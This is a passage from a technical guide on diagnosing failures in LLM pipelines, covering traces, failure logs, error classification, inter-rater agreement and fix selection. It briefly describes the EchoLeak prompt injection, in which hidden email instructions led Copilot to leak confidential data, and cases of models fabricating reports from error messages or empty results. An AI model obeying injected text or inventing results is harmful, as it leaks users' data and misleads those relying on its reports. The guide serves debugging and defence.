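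Fixed items cannot show that an unchanged judge is failing on new kinds of output, so a team also needs fresh labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix collects such labels for short texts that explain why it recommends a title. Each week, at least three people label each of about 300 explanations, including ones that the judge passed, with extra weight on newer titles. An alert goes out if the judge's agreement with the majority label falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's.

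This limit allows for weeks when the cases are hard, but careless raters would also widen it. No alert occurred during a five-week test, so the response to an alert has not been tried in live use. The weekly reviews still found problems that the agreement scores did not show, including explanations that met every required criterion but were confusing to read.

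## What to record about each failure

Detectors and audits can show that an output is wrong, but finding the cause depends on what the pipeline saved during the run. Investigators work from the trace, which the software saves automatically for every run, and the failure-log entry, which a person writes after finding an error. The trace has to be thorough, because nobody can recover a prompt or tool result that is missing from it. The entry can be short and link to the trace for details.

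### What a trace needs

The most developed common format is OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes how software records its own operation. A trace in this format consists of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call, a document search or a tool call. Each span has its own ID and the ID of the span that started it, so an engineer can see which step led to which.

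| Needed to reconstruct a run | Fields in the conventions | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model requested, model that responded | Yes |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p, top-k, seed | Yes, if the request sets them |
| Instructions and messages | System instructions, input messages, output messages | No |
| Retrieved passages | Search query, document IDs and relevance scores | No |
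| Tool use | Arguments and result | No |
| Errors | Error type | Yes, if the operation fails |

The standard is unfinished, and field names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21.

The attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* omits some information that matters for diagnosis. It has a prompt name and an agent version but no prompt version, so two runs can carry the same prompt name even if someone edited the wording between them. A team can add a field for a version number or a hash (a short code computed from the prompt's text that changes when the text does). The list requires only an ID and a score for each retrieved document. If someone later edits the document, its ID will lead to text the model never saw, so the trace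 should also store the passage.

The conventions keep errors separate from data. A span stores a tool's result only if the call succeeded, and a failed call gets an error type instead. The "platform crisis" began when software failed to make this separation. But the error type is a short code such as "500" or "timeout", so engineers need to record the full error message too. Otherwise the trace will not show the cause, just as Wu's evening digest did not when an exhausted quota became "502: Bad Gateway". If a tool returns half the rows with a success code, the trace contains no error, and an engineer can find the fault only by comparing the stored result with the database.

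By default, the conventions leave out the content of messages because it is large and often sensitive. Leaving it out makes diagnosis much harder. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected full traces of 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts labeled the step at which each failure became inevitable. An AI agent that could search the whole trace named the right step in 30% of cases. Without the metadata, which describes the system's design and configuration, it was right in 23%; without the inputs to each step, 19%; and without either, 17%. Inputs probably matter so much because a wrong total looks the same whether the agent added incorrectly or received only half the rows.

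### Privacy and retention

OpenTelemetry offers three options: omit the content, store it in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference to it in the spans. It recommends the third for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, because separate storage allows separate access controls. Engineers can then monitor timings and error codes without being able to read customers' messages.

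*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default for an initial period, and keep them longer if an investigation requires it. It also suggests keeping logs longer for riskier uses, such as financial decisions. One of its examples is Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies.

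The silent failures in Wu's system lasted up to 60 days, so a 30-day retention limit would have deleted the records from the first half of the longest one before anyone noticed it. Engineers could still have studied recent runs, but they could not have compared the first bad run with the last good one. A reasonable compromise is to delete message content on schedule but keep model names, prompt hashes, settings, error codes and timestamps for longer. Whoever finds a failure should immediately copy its trace and the trace of a comparable good run to storage exempt from automatic deletion.

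Ezell and colleagues recommend redacting the logs that go into incident reports. The redaction should preserve the distinctions that explain the error. If a pipeline gave one customer another's balance, blacking out both names would hide the mistake, but replacing them with "Customer A" and "Customer B" would not. Some providers agree to retain no data for approved customers, in which case a full investigation may be impossible unless the customer keeps its own traces.

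### Replaying a failed run

With a complete trace, an engineer can repeat a failed step with the same inputs, but the model may respond differently. Setting the seed does not guarantee the same response; OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result". The provider may also have withdrawn the model. Search results and database contents change too, so a replay should use the tool results stored in the trace.

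Steps that involve no model or outside service usually replay exactly. In every replay of the "platform crisis", the malformed character would break the request and the error message would end up in the cache. Only the fabricated analysis would vary, so an engineer could reproduce the fault without calling a model. Saved traces also make debugging faster. hamel.dev's *Observability in LLM Applications* describes an engineer who had to run an agent from the beginning for every test, and notes that saved traces let developers work on one component at a time.

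Replaying can also test a suspected cause. The engineer changes one step, reruns the rest of the pipeline and checks whether the outcome changes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that blaming an earlier step requires a test of this kind. But a single rerun proves little. If the unchanged pipeline fails 60% of the time, a useless change will appear to work in 40% of reruns. Ten successes in a row are much stronger evidence, because a useless change would produce them only about once in 10,000 attempts (0.4¹⁰).

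### How well software finds the failing step

Long traces take time to read, so researchers have tried to build software that takes a failed trace and identifies the agent and step responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the failing step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. Identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step, because an agent may take many steps and choosing any of them leads to the right agent.

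*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of labeled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% in identifying the step. Who&When records only what the agents wrote, not what they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that, without this input, the cause can't be identified reliably in at least 21% of the benchmark's 184 cases. Their own test used full traces and produced higher scores. The table gives averages over the three systems.

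| Method | Right agent | Right step | Right step, without the task's correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once | 62.2% | 28.1% | 22.7% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the error | 38.9% | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Read one step at a time | 60.9% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Agent that searches the trace | 65.9% | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| Agent that also reruns the system | 66.7% | 33.3% | 27.6% |

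The software had access to the correct answer for the first two columns of figures, but not for the last. Operators often do not have the answer, so the last column is closer to ordinary debugging. Rerunning the system added 3 percentage points with the answer and 1.5 without it.

Newer models have not solved the problem with simple prompting. *ReCast* (October 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash on Who&When and on Chen and colleagues' benchmark. When the models read one step at a time, they found the right step in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the set of traces. Better results are probably possible, because this method was one of the weaker ones in the paper's table and stronger models exist.

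*CatchBench* (2026) describes two other projects that have concentrated on better test data. AgentDebug includes 200 failures labeled by experts, and it restarts a task from the step it identifies as faulty. Who&When Pro has 12,326 traces in which researchers inserted the error themselves, so they know where it is. Inserted errors may not resemble natural ones, though, and they can leave clues. *BLADE* (2026) had to remove data that revealed the errors' locations before using the benchmark.

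Some of the low scores reflect ambiguity. In the first round of labeling for Chen and colleagues' benchmark, experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. Suppose one agent invents a figure at step 4 and another, assigned to check figures, approves it at step 6. The earliest error is at step 4, but Chen and colleagues would blame step 6, because the system could still have recovered until then. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows more than one point of view on the cause. *DeFA* (2026) also counts predictions that fall within one or three steps of the label, which makes sense for debugging because a near miss still shortens the search.

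At 30% accuracy, the software identifies the wrong step in seven out of ten failures. Its output can help someone decide where to start reading, but the failure log should record whether a person or a rerun confirmed it.

### Diagnostic tools that return nothing

An investigation can also fail because its tools do, as happened during the 60-day backup failure in Wu's system. The error message was "operation not permitted". Over several weeks, the operators considered six explanations and ruled out each one:

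- the format of the drive
- file ownership
- access-control lists, which set detailed permissions
- interference from a background program
- locks from disk snapshots
- a physical disconnection

The actual cause was a macOS privacy rule that denies scheduled jobs full disk access by default. The same rule blocked the tools that list open files, access-control lists and snapshots, and the diagnostic software recorded their empty output as normal. Three of the six explanations depended on this information. An empty list of open files, for example, looks like evidence that no other program is using the drive. The empty results could not have shown that the explanations were wrong. The operators found the cause only when they read the operating system's log, which listed the denied requests.

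Wu then changed the tools to save error messages separately and to label blocked attempts "sandbox_denied". The log now shows whether a search found nothing or could not run. A summary elsewhere in the system had a similar flaw. It counted checks with the status "fail" but not "error", so it reported that every rule held even though some checks had crashed.

OpenTelemetry (2026) points out in a November post that an empty monitoring dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. One safeguard is to send a known test event at regular intervals. If it does not appear, the reporting has failed.

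### Fields in a failure-log entry

Whoever confirms an error should open an entry right away and fill in the cause as the investigation proceeds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes that official reports on AI incidents have linked initial, follow-up and final versions, with each item in the initial report marked as known, estimated or unknown. The same marks are useful in an internal log, because without them someone reading the entry six months later could mistake a first-day guess for a finding.

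| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| ID, status and links to traces | Connects the entry to its evidence and to later updates |
| Wrong output, correct output and evidence | Lets another person confirm the error and provides the expected result for a test |
| Effect on users | Helps set priorities |
| Start, discovery and repair times | Gives the length of the silence and helps identify the change that caused the failure |
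| Who or what noticed, and how | Shows which readers and checks find errors |
| Checks that passed during the failure | Exposes blind spots |
| Versions and settings | Allows a replay and a comparison with the last good run |
| Causal chain and failing step | Connects the first fault to what the user saw, with the component at each step |
| Trigger, amplifier and concealer | Separates the event that started the failure from the weaknesses that spread and hid it |
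| Why now | Identifies conditions that had not occurred together before |
| Explanations ruled out, with evidence | Prevents repeated work and lets others check the reasoning |
| Error class | Groups the failure with others that share its mechanism |
| Fix and the test of the fix | Records what changed and how anyone knows that it worked |
| Later recurrences | Shows whether the fix lasted |

Wu considers how long a silent failure went unnoticed and who noticed it to be the most informative fields to record. In Wu's experience, finding such a failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it, so a log of repair times alone would miss most of the delay. The failures that went unnoticed longest came from places where no test ran, such as the operating system's permissions, and not from the most complex code. Recording how long failures went unnoticed can therefore show a team where it needs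 more monitoring.

A recurrence should get its own entry, linked to the original. Reopening the old entry and overwriting its dates would erase the evidence that the first fix failed.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu divides the cause of a failure into three layers. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing it. For example, when the weekly review job published leftover headings, the trigger was a failed model call, the amplifier was the fallback script that presented the headings as a review, and the concealer was the status file that always recorded a model as the writer.

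The division helps a team decide what to fix, because the team can change its own scripts but cannot prevent every failed model call or malformed character. Wu reports that every recurrence in the study followed a fix that had dealt only with the trigger. This is a pattern in one system, and the people who made the fixes also classified the causes. The layers can also overlap. In the "platform crisis", storing an error message as data both spread the error and helped to hide it.

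### A completed entry

The following entry describes the "platform crisis". Wu's paper does not give exact times for the incident or name who noticed it, so the entry marks those fields as not given.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | A digest analyzing a "Hugging Face platform crisis" | Known |
| Correct output | A notice that the first stage had failed, with no analysis | Estimated |
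| Effect on users | One user received a false report as a routine digest | Known |
| Date | Between April 9 and June 2, 2026 | Estimated |
| Length of silence | Hours to days, the range for the system's four fabrications | Estimated |
| Noticed by | | Unknown |
| Checks that passed | All automated tests and monitors | Known |
| Model | Qwen3-235B, the system's main model | Estimated |
| Causal chain | Malformed character → incomplete request → error 400 → error message stored as a signal → fabricated analysis | Known |
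| Failing step | A script saved diagnostic messages in the cache as signals | Estimated |
| Trigger | Half of a two-part character code in text from the web | Known |
| Amplifier | The logging function wrote to standard output, which the script captured as data | Known |
| Concealer | No check on the contents of the cache, and a digest in the usual format | Estimated |
| Why now | The malformed character exposed an existing fault in the logging function | Estimated |
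| Explanations ruled out | | Unknown |
| Error class | D, chained fabrication | Known |
| Main fix | Send diagnostic messages to standard error | Known |
| Other fixes | Remove malformed characters, handle encoding errors, and warn the model about polluted input | Known |
| Check against recurrence | An automatic scan of every script for diagnostics on standard output | Known |
| Recurrences | None recorded by June 11, 2026 | Known |

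The main fix added three characters to one line. In simplified form, the logging function changed like this:

```
log() { echo "$1"; }        # before: the message joins the results
log() { echo "$1" >&2; }    # after: the message goes to standard error
```

After this change, the script no longer stores the error message as a signal. It could still store an empty result, and Kaynar and colleagues found that agents sometimes fabricate answers from empty results too. A safer repair would also stop the second stage whenever the first fails.

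### Comparison with agent incident reports

Ezell and colleagues designed their proposal for incidents in which an agent causes harm, and for investigators who may work outside the company that built it. They therefore separate what goes into a report from what developers keep and supply on request. A report would contain redacted logs, the exact model and system versions, non-sensitive settings, and each tool's description and version. Developers would keep the complete logs, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For an online shopping agent, that state would include the contents of the cart.

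The framework sorts causes by where they arise. System factors include training, instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observation, understanding, decision-making or action, though the term does not imply a human-like mind. In the "platform crisis", the logging function would be a system factor and the malformed character a contextual one. The model treated error messages as news, which would be an error of understanding.

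The last category adds to Wu's three layers, which attribute failures to the software around the model. A team that records it can ask whether another model would have recognized the error messages. Wu pays more attention to why nobody noticed the failure, and wants Ezell and colleagues' reports to include how long it went unnoticed and who noticed it. An internal log can easily hold both sets of fields.

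In the EchoLeak vulnerability, hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning. They would need to treat the reasoning with some caution, because it does not always match the process that produced the model's answer.

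## Sorting failures into error classes

Sorting a log of a hundred failures into error classes makes it easier to see which problem to fix first, provided that two people reading the same entry would choose the same class. Guides to testing language-model software describe a sorting method borrowed from qualitative research, where people use it to find patterns in interviews and field notes.

### Reading traces and grouping notes

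Husain and Shankar describe two stages. In open coding, someone who knows the subject reads traces and writes a free-form note on what went wrong in each. In axial coding, they group similar notes, name the groups and count the failures in each group. A language model can propose groups. Langfuse's *Error analysis*, a guide from a company that makes software for storing and evaluating traces, advises people to refine the names and split any group that combines two root causes.

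The notes come first because a ready-made list of error classes affects how a reader sorts failures. In Zhang and colleagues' study, for example, the judge filed shopping-cart faults under brand voice.

Husain and Shankar recommend noting the first failure in a trace, because it can cause later ones. If a search returns the wrong patient's record, every later statement about that patient may be wrong, but there is only one fault to repair. Noting only the first failure leaves unrelated later errors uncounted, so a team can give those their own entries.

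According to Husain and Shankar, roughly 100 varied traces are usually enough to start with, and the reader can stop when new traces no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing ones. The estimator that Kalai and colleagues applied to facts that appear once in training data gives a rough check on when to stop. If 4 of 100 failures are each the only one in their class, the chance that the next failure will need a new class is about 4%. This assumes a random sample. If an agent picked the traces because they resembled known failures, the true chance is probably higher.

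Langfuse recommends labeling the whole sample with the classes once they are settled, then computing a rate for each class. The reader wrote the earliest notes before the last classes existed, so they may have overlooked failures that belong in those classes. Langfuse also recommends repeating the analysis after a prompt rewrite or a change of model, since either can introduce new kinds of failure.

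### Rules for each class

Readers can interpret a class name such as "wrong summary" in too many ways. Each class needs rules for what to include and exclude, especially where it borders on another class. A pipeline that summarizes medical papers might start with three classes.

| Class | Include | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The cited work does not exist | A real work with an error in its title or date |
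| Misread source | The right passage reached the model, but the summary contradicts it or adds to it | Cases where the passage was incomplete or out of date |
| Bad input | An earlier step gave the model an incomplete, outdated or wrong passage | Cases where the passage was sound and the model misused it |

The team also needs a label for failures that fit no class and one for correct outputs that a faulty check rejected, which would otherwise be recorded as model errors. Faulty checks can be common. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 243 failed attempts to repair software. In 40 of them (16.5%), the repair was plausible, but the test rejected it for being in the wrong format or for missing a requirement that the task had not stated. One test required a program to receive the option "-Xutf8" as a single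 item. Gemini 3 Pro supplied "-X" and "utf8" as two items, which works equally well.

### Measuring agreement

Husain and Shankar prefer to have one expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", make the decisions. This avoids long disputes but doesn't show whether anyone else could apply the classes. A second person can test that by labeling the same failures independently, using only the written rules.

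Simple percentage agreement overstates the result, because two people who labeled at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of failures on which the two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but used every class as often as they actually did. Suppose two people label 50 failures.

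| | B: invented source | B: misread source | B: bad input | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented source | 18 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A: misread source | 1 | 12 | 7 | 20 |
| A: bad input | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Total for B | 20 | 15 | 15 | 50 |

The two raters agree on 18 + 12 + 7 = 37 of the 50 failures, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.74. The probability that both would pick "invented source" by chance is 20/50 × 20/50 = 0.16. For the other two classes it is 20/50 × 15/50 = 0.12 and 10/50 × 15/50 = 0.06, so the total agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.34. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or 0.61.

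This is just above 0.6, a conventional threshold for substantial agreement, but the table shows that seven of the 13 disagreements are of the same kind. A called these failures misread sources, and B called them bad input. Perhaps A never opened the stored passage to see what had reached the model. A new rule could require this step. If it settled all seven cases in B's favor, agreement would rise to 88% and kappa to 0.82. The pair should then label a fresh sample, because they would have written the rule to fit the old one.

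The new rule would also cut A's count of misread sources from 20 to 13, although the pipeline had not changed. A team that revises its rules therefore has to relabel older entries before comparing one month with another.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high. Suppose two people each put 10 of 100 failures in a rare class and the rest in a common one, but only 5 failures are in the rare class for both. They agree on 90 failures, but they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. The low value correctly reflects poor agreement on the rare class, where each person confirmed only half of the other's labels.

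The best-known research example is MAST, Cemri and colleagues' 2025 list of failures in multi-agent systems. Six annotators read 200 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from seven open-source frameworks and derived 14 failure modes in three groups. Three of the annotators independently labeled 15 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88. The collection has since grown to more than 1,600 annotated traces, as Wu notes, but the kappa covers only those 15. A failure mode that occurs in 5% of traces has a 46% chance of not appearing in a sample of 15 (0.95¹⁵), so the test may have provided little evidence of agreement on the rarer modes.

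Careful labeling takes a lot of time. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) spent about 720 person-hours on failures in 150 software-repair tasks. Two annotators labeled each case, with kappas of 0.72 to 0.77, and discussion between them left at most 8% of cases unresolved. A model could replace the second annotator, but *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that model judges sometimes disagreed on detailed failure labels even when given the same inputs and definitions.

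High agreement between two reviewers shows that they apply the rules in the same way, but both may still be wrong about the cause of a failure if they read the same misleading trace.

### Symptom, location, mechanism or remedy

A team also has to decide what failures in the same class should have in common. For example, software stored error messages as news, and a model then wrote a digest about a "Hugging Face platform crisis". That digest could go into four different classes.

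| Principle | Class | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | False news in a digest | Counting effects on users | Unrelated faults can look the same |
| Location | Failures of the "dream" job | Assigning the repair | A fault that recurs in several jobs ends up in several classes |
| Mechanism | Error messages stored as data | Finding the same fault elsewhere | Requires a diagnosis |
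| Remedy | Keep diagnostics apart from results | Planning repairs | Unknown until somebody has found a fix |

Wu first sorted the incidents by location and then discarded that version. Unrelated jobs kept failing through the same mechanisms, such as parsing a model's output by line position or copying code that suppressed error messages. Knowing which job had failed therefore did not help Wu predict or prevent the next failure. However, a single program that searched the whole codebase for the suppression code protected every job at once.

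This is a good reason to classify failures mainly by mechanism, though a log can still record symptom and location in separate fields. Symptoms are useful early on because they are visible before anyone diagnoses the fault. Remedies are a good test of whether the classes are the right size. If two groups of failures in one class need different repairs, the team should consider splitting it. Wu's class for omissions and blind spots is a candidate for splitting because it combines skipped deployment steps with diagnostic tools that the operating system had blocked.

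Wu compared each new incident with the existing classes, and split a class or added a new one when two incidents in a row did not match. This rule prevents a single odd case from changing the scheme, but it can be slow. If a new mechanism caused one incident in five and all other incidents matched, it would take 30 incidents on average to see two non-matches in a row, and Wu's study had only 22. A team could instead set unmatched incidents aside and create a class as soon as two of them share a mechanism, which would take 10 incidents on average in the same example.

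The five classes did not change over the last nine incidents. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because a mechanism that causes one incident in ten would have a 39% chance of not appearing among nine (0.9⁹).

### Why published catalogues differ

In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) automated both stages of coding. For each benchmark failure, they gave the open model gpt-oss-120b the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. gpt-oss-120b identified the first major error and gave it a short label. It then grouped the labels into categories, revising the categories as it read more batches, and assigned each failure to one category.

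The researchers used this method on 7,049 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The result, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories, and the ten largest account for 84% of the failures. The most common errors are missing required elements (15.6%) and misinterpreted specifications (11.5%). Factual errors, which include fabricated facts, make up 5.7%.

To test the assignments, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave a second model each sampled failure with its assigned category and a random alternative. The second model chose the assigned category 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A random alternative is often easy to reject, so a harder test would pair the assigned category with the most similar one, such as "incomplete reasoning" with "missing required element".

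Two studies of failed software repairs show how much error classifications depend on the rules used to assign them. Both used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with tests that check each repair.

| Catalogue | Material | Classes | Sorted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Traces from seven multi-agent frameworks | 14 in 3 groups | System design, coordination or verification |
| ErrorAtlas | 7,049 wrong answers to benchmark questions | 17 | The skill the model failed to show |
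| Jiang and colleagues | 243 failed repairs | 11 in 5 groups | Stage of the repair |
| Liu and colleagues | 342 failures in 150 repair tasks | 25 in 9 categories | Stage of the repair |
| Wu | 22 silent failures in one system | 5 | Mechanism |

Jiang and colleagues attributed only 7% of failures to not finding all the code that needed changing. Liu and colleagues call this stage localization, and they found localization errors in 51.3% of the tasks that a tool called Agentless failed. Some of this difference probably comes from the systems tested. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Jiang and colleagues tested agents based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which could explore the code freely.

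The rest of the difference may come from how the two teams labeled failures. Jiang and colleagues gave each failure one label, for the earliest decisive error, while Liu and colleagues allowed several. The teams also classified failures caused by misleading suggestions differently. People who report a software problem often suggest a fix, which may be wrong. When a wrong suggestion led a model to the wrong code, Liu and colleagues called it a localization error. Jiang and colleagues counted 27 failures in which hints or leftover comments distracted the model, but filed them under problem understanding. Reclassifying all 27 as localization errors would raise their localization figure from 7% to 18%.

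Jiang and colleagues' percentages describe failed attempts, not kinds of task. Each model in their study tried each of 100 tasks three times, so one very hard task could contribute nine failures to the total.

### Whether a general list fits a pipeline

A shared list of error classes allows comparisons between models and over time, but Ashury-Tahan and colleagues think a dedicated list is best for many needs. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, their method produced only five categories, and the distribution of GPT-4o's errors resembled the one the benchmark's creators had found by hand.

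ErrorAtlas has no category for false input. Its categories describe errors in a model's responses to benchmark tasks, so the "platform crisis" would probably count as a factual error. That label would direct attention to the model rather than the logging function that needed repair.

MAST covers interactions between agents but fits some systems poorly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares it with a new list of failure modes for agents that serve different people and keep private information. Some of the new modes have no counterpart in MAST because they occur only when agents are separated in this way. Three MAST modes (lost conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps) do not arise in these systems because each agent keeps its own context. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three observed failures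 with MAST. Two fit clearly, but the third, in which agents seeking consensus settled on a midpoint, had no clean match.

Even an error class that fits may not explain why runs fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations and compared failed runs with successful ones. The table shows how often runs in each group contained "incorrect verification", in which an agent approves faulty output.

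| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Incorrect verification appeared in nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs but also in half of its successful ones, so somebody who read only the failures might mistake it for the cause. A team should therefore also label some successful runs. It is safest to build classes from the pipeline's own traces first, then check them against a general list for gaps. Counts also need correcting for the kinds of error that detectors miss.

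### How many classes to expect

Finding a new class becomes harder as the catalogue grows, because most new failures belong to classes that it already contains. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, propose a formula for how much harder. They first separate four levels:

1. Events are the individual failures that somebody observed.
2. Labels are the categories that researchers choose for them, such as the 17 in ErrorAtlas.
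3. Underlying modes are the real groupings that the labels approximate. Nobody can observe them directly.
4. Interventions are the tools that prevent failures.

Suppose a model produces ten wrong totals in financial reports, which count as ten events. One analyst might label them all "calculation errors", while another separates arithmetic from unit conversion. The underlying failure mode may be the same in every case, and running the calculation in Python could fix both kinds of error. The number of labels therefore depends partly on how finely the analyst sorts the errors.

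The formula applies to the labels found in a fixed deployment, with the same tasks, data formats, tools, users, sources and standards. Reviewing contracts from one country is a different deployment from reviewing contracts from several. If *C* is the number of classes found after *T* failures, Arbuzov and colleagues assume that

*C* ≤ *A* + σ ln *T*

until the team has found every class. *A* and σ are constants for the deployment. Rearranging gives the smallest number of failures that could reveal *C* classes:

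*T* ≥ e^((*C* − *A*)/σ)

If the number of classes stays at the limit, finding five more multiplies *T* by e^(5/σ). With σ = 1.85, the value Arbuzov and colleagues use for planning, this is e^2.70, or about 15. A team that found 12 classes in its first 200 failures would need about 3,000 failures to reach 17. Finding ten more classes would take about 220 times as many failures.

The factor of 15 applies only when a team has found as many classes as the formula allows. A team that had found 8 when the formula allowed 12 might find the next few quickly.

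The larger problem is the evidence for the formula, which Arbuzov and colleagues call a postulate. They took the final number of classes in three published catalogues, set *A* to zero and calculated σ, which ranged from 0.87 to 1.85. At 0.87, finding five more classes would require over 300 times as many failures. They assumed that ErrorAtlas came from at least 10,000 failures, but it came from 7,049, which raises its σ to 1.92 and means five more classes would require about 13 times as many failures. The choice of *A* matters more than this correction, because one final count cannot determine two constants. Setting *A* to 8 would fit ErrorAtlas equally well, but five more classes would then require about 140 times as many failures.

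A power law is also possible. It describes how the number of different words grows with the length of a text:

*C* = *KT*ᵇ

Arbuzov and colleagues estimate *b* at 0.24 to 0.32, again from final counts. At those values, going from 17 classes to 22 would take (22/17)^(1/*b*) times as many failures, which is only two to three times as many. A power law with *K* = 1 and *b* = 0.32 passes through ErrorAtlas' 17 classes just as the logarithmic curve does, so we can't tell from the catalogue which curve is right. The difference between 3 times and 15 times as many failures is large for a team deciding whether to keep reading traces.

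The catalogue by Liu and colleagues shows how the level of detail affects the test. With *A* = 0 and σ = 1.85, the formula allows at most 10.8 classes after 342 failures. Their 9 main categories are within that limit, but their 25 subcategories are far above it. A larger *A* or σ would raise the limit enough to include the subcategories, but a formula with two adjustable constants can fit almost any single count. The sorting software can also limit the count. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues set a maximum of 25 categories, so their list could not have grown beyond that however many failures they added.

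A better test would track the number of classes, *C*, as failures accumulate. A team could shuffle its log, count the classes among the first 10, 20, 50 and 100 failures, and average the results over many shuffles. A straight line would support the logarithmic formula if it appears when *C* is plotted against ln *T*, and the power law if it appears when ln *C* is plotted against ln *T*. Arbuzov and colleagues know of no published curve of this kind for language-model errors. The test would still count only classes that somebody had already recognized.

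### Public catalogues

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the news, of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, and groups reports about the same event. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a database of court decisions about filings that contain material fabricated by AI. It records details such as the court, the kind of false material and any penalty. Both databases mainly describe symptoms and consequences, because outsiders rarely see a trace.

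Neither is a good source of fixes. A court decision may record that a judge fined a lawyer, but it usually doesn't record whether the lawyer's firm then changed its procedures or whether the change worked.

Error catalogues also lack denominators. Charlotin's database does not count AI-assisted filings that contained no false material, so it cannot give an error rate. If the number of cases doubled in a year, lawyers might have used AI twice as often with the same error rate, or judges might have started checking citations more carefully. The database also omits cases that nobody noticed.

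A team can still use these databases to find kinds of error it has not yet seen. A law firm that checks only whether each cited case exists could learn from them to also check for false quotations attributed to real cases.

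## Recording fixes and testing whether they worked

Public databases of AI failures seldom record which fix worked, so a team has to build that record from its own failure log. Each log entry lists an error class and a fix. The team can use the entries to fill a table with a row for each class and a column for each fix, where each cell shows the share of errors in that class that the fix removed.

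### A table of classes and fixes

The table below describes an imaginary pipeline that summarizes medical papers. The citation lookup searches a database for each cited work. The passage check compares each claim with the passage it cites, and the input check stops the run if a retrieved document is incomplete or out of date.

| Error class | Share of all errors | Removed by citation lookup | Removed by passage check | Removed by input check |
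|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 40% | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| Misread source | 30% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Bad input | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Wrong calculation | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All errors | 100% | 36% | 47% | 16% |

A zero means somebody tested the fix on that class of error and it had no effect. Untested cells should stay blank, and a negative number can record a fix that made a class more common. Each cell should also link to its test, because results from a few cases are uncertain. If a fix removed 9 of 10 errors, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

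Every fix takes time to run and maintain, so a team may have to choose among them. Arbuzov and colleagues treat this choice as a weighted coverage problem. Let *p*ᵢ be class *i*'s share of all errors and *r*ᵢⱼ the share of that class that fix *j* removes. The team looks for the set *S* of at most *m* fixes that gives the largest value of

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ × max(*r*ᵢⱼ for *j* in *S*)

For each class, the formula counts only the best fix in the set. With *m* = 2, the three possible pairs remove the following shares of all errors:

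- Citation lookup and passage check: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 51%
- Citation lookup and input check: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 52%
- Passage check and input check: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 63%

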